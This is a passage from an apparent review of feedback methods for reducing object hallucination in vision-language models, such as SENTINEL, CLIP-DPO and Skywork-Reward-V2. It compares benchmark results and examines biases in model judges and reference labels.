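| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLAIF-V | CLIP-DPO | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with a hallucination | 52.7% | 7.8% | – | 4.3% |
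| AMBER, hallucination rate | 8.4% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| AMBER, answers with a hallucination | 35.5% | 15.7% | 16.6% | 14.6% |
| HallusionBench, questions on illusions and false assumptions | 46.9 | 35.4 | – | 47.6 |
| VQAv2, short questions | 78.5 | 75.2 | – | 78.4 |
| TextVQA, reading text in images | 58.2 | 55.1 | 56.4 | 58.2 |
| ScienceQA, science questions | 66.8 | 68.2 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MM-Vet, mixed abilities | 31.0 | 29.9 | – | 32.6 |

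SENTINEL reduced the share of answers with a hallucination by 92% on Object HalBench, and the hallucination rate by 65% on AMBER. None of the general scores fell by more than 0.1 points. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA showed a similar pattern.

RLAIF-V had almost the same hallucination rate on AMBER but lost more than 11 points on HallusionBench, another case of a model that invents fewer objects in descriptions but answers questions worse. SENTINEL was trained only on descriptions, yet its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions also rose, from 71.5% to 76.1%.

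CHAIR-DPO reduced hallucinations more on COCO-based tests than on AMBER, possibly because it trained on COCO's label list. SENTINEL doesn't use that list, but it also reduced hallucinated mentions more on Object HalBench (91%) than on AMBER (65%), so a shared list can't be the whole explanation.

The main results omit AMBER's coverage score, so they don't show whether SENTINEL's descriptions also lost real objects. This omission is serious because the method's preferred sentences favour easily detected objects. Peng and colleagues found that when they removed a hallucination from the second sentence of a description, the untrained model went on to name more real objects and fewer false ones. That makes a large loss of coverage less likely, but it doesn't measure the trained model's coverage.

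Part of the improvement came from using accurate earlier sentences as the context for each comparison. A model trained this way hallucinated in 4.3% of answers on Object HalBench, compared with 8.6% when the context was whatever the model would normally have written and 14.3% when it was hallucinated sentences. The labels came from the same detectors in all three cases, so a training method's results depend on more than the quality of its labels.

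### Ranking captions without looking for objects

An image-text model can score a caption without first dividing it into objects. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, learned from a very large number of captioned images to measure how well a text matches a picture. *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) uses small vision-language models to write several captions for each image and a CLIP model to rank them. It keeps pairs whose scores are far enough apart and whose lengths are similar, so that a caption doesn't win because it is short. With some added question-and-answer pairs, this produced 750,000 training pairs without new human labels.

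CLIP can reward details that a label list would ignore, such as the breed of a dog. Ouali and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe the main object in a photograph, then matched its description to a list of categories. After CLIP-DPO training, its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 44.8% on pet breeds and from 7.3% to 16.3% on flowers.

However, CLIP's scores are unreliable. The team had GPT-4 add errors to accurate captions and kept the cases in which LLaVA gave the false caption a higher probability than the true one. CLIP scored the true caption higher in 83% of the cases with an added object, but in only 59% for the type of error it handled worst, where guessing would give 50%. The test used only 61 to 119 cases of each type, all of which LLaVA had got wrong, so CLIP may do better on ordinary errors. The team also removed long captions because CLIP learned mainly from short texts, but models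 hallucinate most in long captions.

Some of the resulting preferences have no clear connection to accuracy. In one published pair, the winner describes an Apple computer and a laptop on a desk, and the loser describes a laptop and a desktop computer on a desk. Both could be true of the same picture, but DPO still trains the model to prefer the first.

On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate fell from 7.8% to 3.7%, but its coverage also fell, from 51.0% to 47.8%. Per 100 labelled objects, the model mentioned roughly 2.5 fewer invented objects and 3 fewer real ones. Similar caption lengths and an unlimited vocabulary evidently didn't prevent the drop in coverage.

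The results for smaller models were weaker. The hallucination rate in captions from MobileVLM-v2 1.7B rose slightly, from 3.8% to 4.2%. Its overall AMBER score still rose from 81.4 to 85.3, because the score also includes yes/no questions, on which the model improved. When Ouali and colleagues used an older CLIP model to rank the captions instead, the overall score was 79.8, lower than before training.

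### People and models labelling together

For text, model judges are now a common substitute for human annotators. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used both to clean up 40 million existing preference pairs, and kept 26 million to train reward models. People labelled a small part of the data, and language models labelled more after seeing similar human-labelled examples. Reward models flagged labels in the rest that looked wrong.

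They then measured how often different ways of labelling agreed with a set of reference labels:

| Who labels the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people together | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Combining models with people raised agreement by six points over people alone on objective questions, but by only one point on subjective ones. That makes sense because a model can run code or check a calculation that an annotator doesn't understand, but no tool can determine which of two reasonable tones a person should prefer.

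The comparison favours the combined methods, though, because of how the reference labels were made. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, made them with the help of search engines and language models. For each pair, the annotators followed guidelines that language models had drafted and people had checked. For some objective questions, a model judged the answers before the annotator saw them. Unaided people were therefore compared with people who had help, and the 93% method was also given examples from the same reference set. On subjective questions, someone who disagrees with the reference label may simply have a different preference.

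A separate experiment avoids this problem by measuring the reward models that result from each kind of labelling. On a group of benchmarks, including some with verifiable answers, the starting model averaged 71.0:

| Annotators see | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and language models | 74.2 |

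Reward models trained on the three groups of data before annotation already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first improvement could be noise. The 3.2-point improvement with the full set of tools is much harder to explain that way. In another test, labels from language models alone added only 0.1 points. Most of the improvement still depended on human judgement, but people judged much better with the tools.

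Liu and colleagues put the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair and the time at ten seconds to five minutes. At their rate of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, nine months of work would produce roughly 80,000 to 120,000 annotations at a cost of about $8,000 to $80,000. That is cheap compared with labelling millions of pairs by hand.

The process also removes information about real disagreement. Annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may miss minority preferences. Cleaning the labels this way reduces errors, but a developer would need to see the disagreement to avoid turning a 60/40 split into near unanimity. The final label is also still only a choice between two whole answers.

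### Judges with the same blind spots

Using several model judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 94% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, compared the choices of six language models and three PhD students on 300 pairs of Chinese answers. The students agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time, and the models agreed with one another 90% to 96% of the time. Agreement between a student and a model ranged from 74% to 90%. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' labels reflect human preferences, and the match was close for one of the students. But the models' greater agreement with one another doesn't make them more accurate, and it may partly reflect shared training data or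 tastes. Students could also declare a tie, which gave them another way to disagree.

The models also tended to favour answers based on whether they came first or second. The team corrected for this by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the scores. Because the order is easy to change, this bias is easier to correct than a preference for familiar content.

Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested for such a preference in models that judge generated images. In one example, the prompt calls for some animal beside a pond and a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the correct image:

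| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| ImageReward, trained on human preferences | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |

A judge that couldn't count branches would be right about half the time. CLIPScore, which is based on CLIP, did much worse than that, so something about the typical images must have raised their scores. GPT-5's results are less clear because they are close to chance and Roy and colleagues counted ties as failures. Some of those failures may be cases in which GPT-5 rated both images the same.

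Human annotators have a typicality bias too, but the HelpSteer evidence for it came from answers with equal correctness ratings. In this experiment the typical image was wrong, and people mostly rejected it. Replacing human annotators with a model judge could therefore make the bias worse. The experiment gives developers a reason to check CLIP-DPO's training data for the same bias, but it doesn't prove the bias is there, because it compares images for one prompt while CLIP-DPO compares captions for one image.

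Gaps in reference labels can also make model judges unreliable. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the reference text it received was incomplete, so they had people count the hallucinations instead.

### Which comparisons were made under equal conditions?

The methods compare as follows on the three kinds of incompleteness:

| Feedback | Is the label list too short? | Can real content count as false? | Does one verdict cover true and false content? |
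|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons (LLaVA-RLHF) | no list | yes, if the annotator is mistaken | yes, the whole answer |
| Marked errors (M-HalDetect) | no list | yes, if the annotator is mistaken | mostly avoided |
| Human corrections (RLHF-V) | no list | yes, if the annotator is mistaken | mostly avoided |
| Two detectors (SENTINEL) | no fixed list, but objects only | yes, if both detectors miss it | yes, within a sentence |
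| Image-text scores (CLIP-DPO) | no list | yes, if the score is wrong | yes, the whole caption |
| People and model judges (Skywork-Reward-V2) | no list | yes, if they share an error | yes, the whole answer |

Only some of the published results isolate the effect of the feedback. Peng and colleagues' detector experiment does, because it changes only how the program labels objects. Liu and colleagues used the same annotators for all three levels of help, on similar datasets. Yu and colleagues' comparison of corrections with choices is less well controlled, since the original answers came from different sources. In the tests of model judges by Jin and colleagues and Roy and colleagues, people and models judged the same items.

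Tables that compare complete methods are much less reliable, even when every method starts from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The CLIP-DPO figures in Peng and colleagues' table are identical to those Ouali and colleagues published, so Peng and colleagues probably took them from the earlier paper instead of running a new test. The source of a figure can matter a lot. For HA-DPO with the same starting model, Ouali and colleagues report 33.6% coverage on AMBER, while Sarkar and colleagues report 49.8%. That 16-point difference is larger than the coverage lost by most of the methods these papers compare.

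In separate papers, SENTINEL and CHAIR-DPO had almost the same hallucination rate on AMBER, 2.9% for SENTINEL and 3.0% for CHAIR-DPO at $\beta = 0.2$, although SENTINEL can check any object and CHAIR-DPO only COCO's 80 categories. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the open vocabulary, because the methods also differ in their images, their training pairs and the length of text they compare. A direct test would run SENTINEL twice, once with its detectors limited to the 80 categories, and measure coverage both times.
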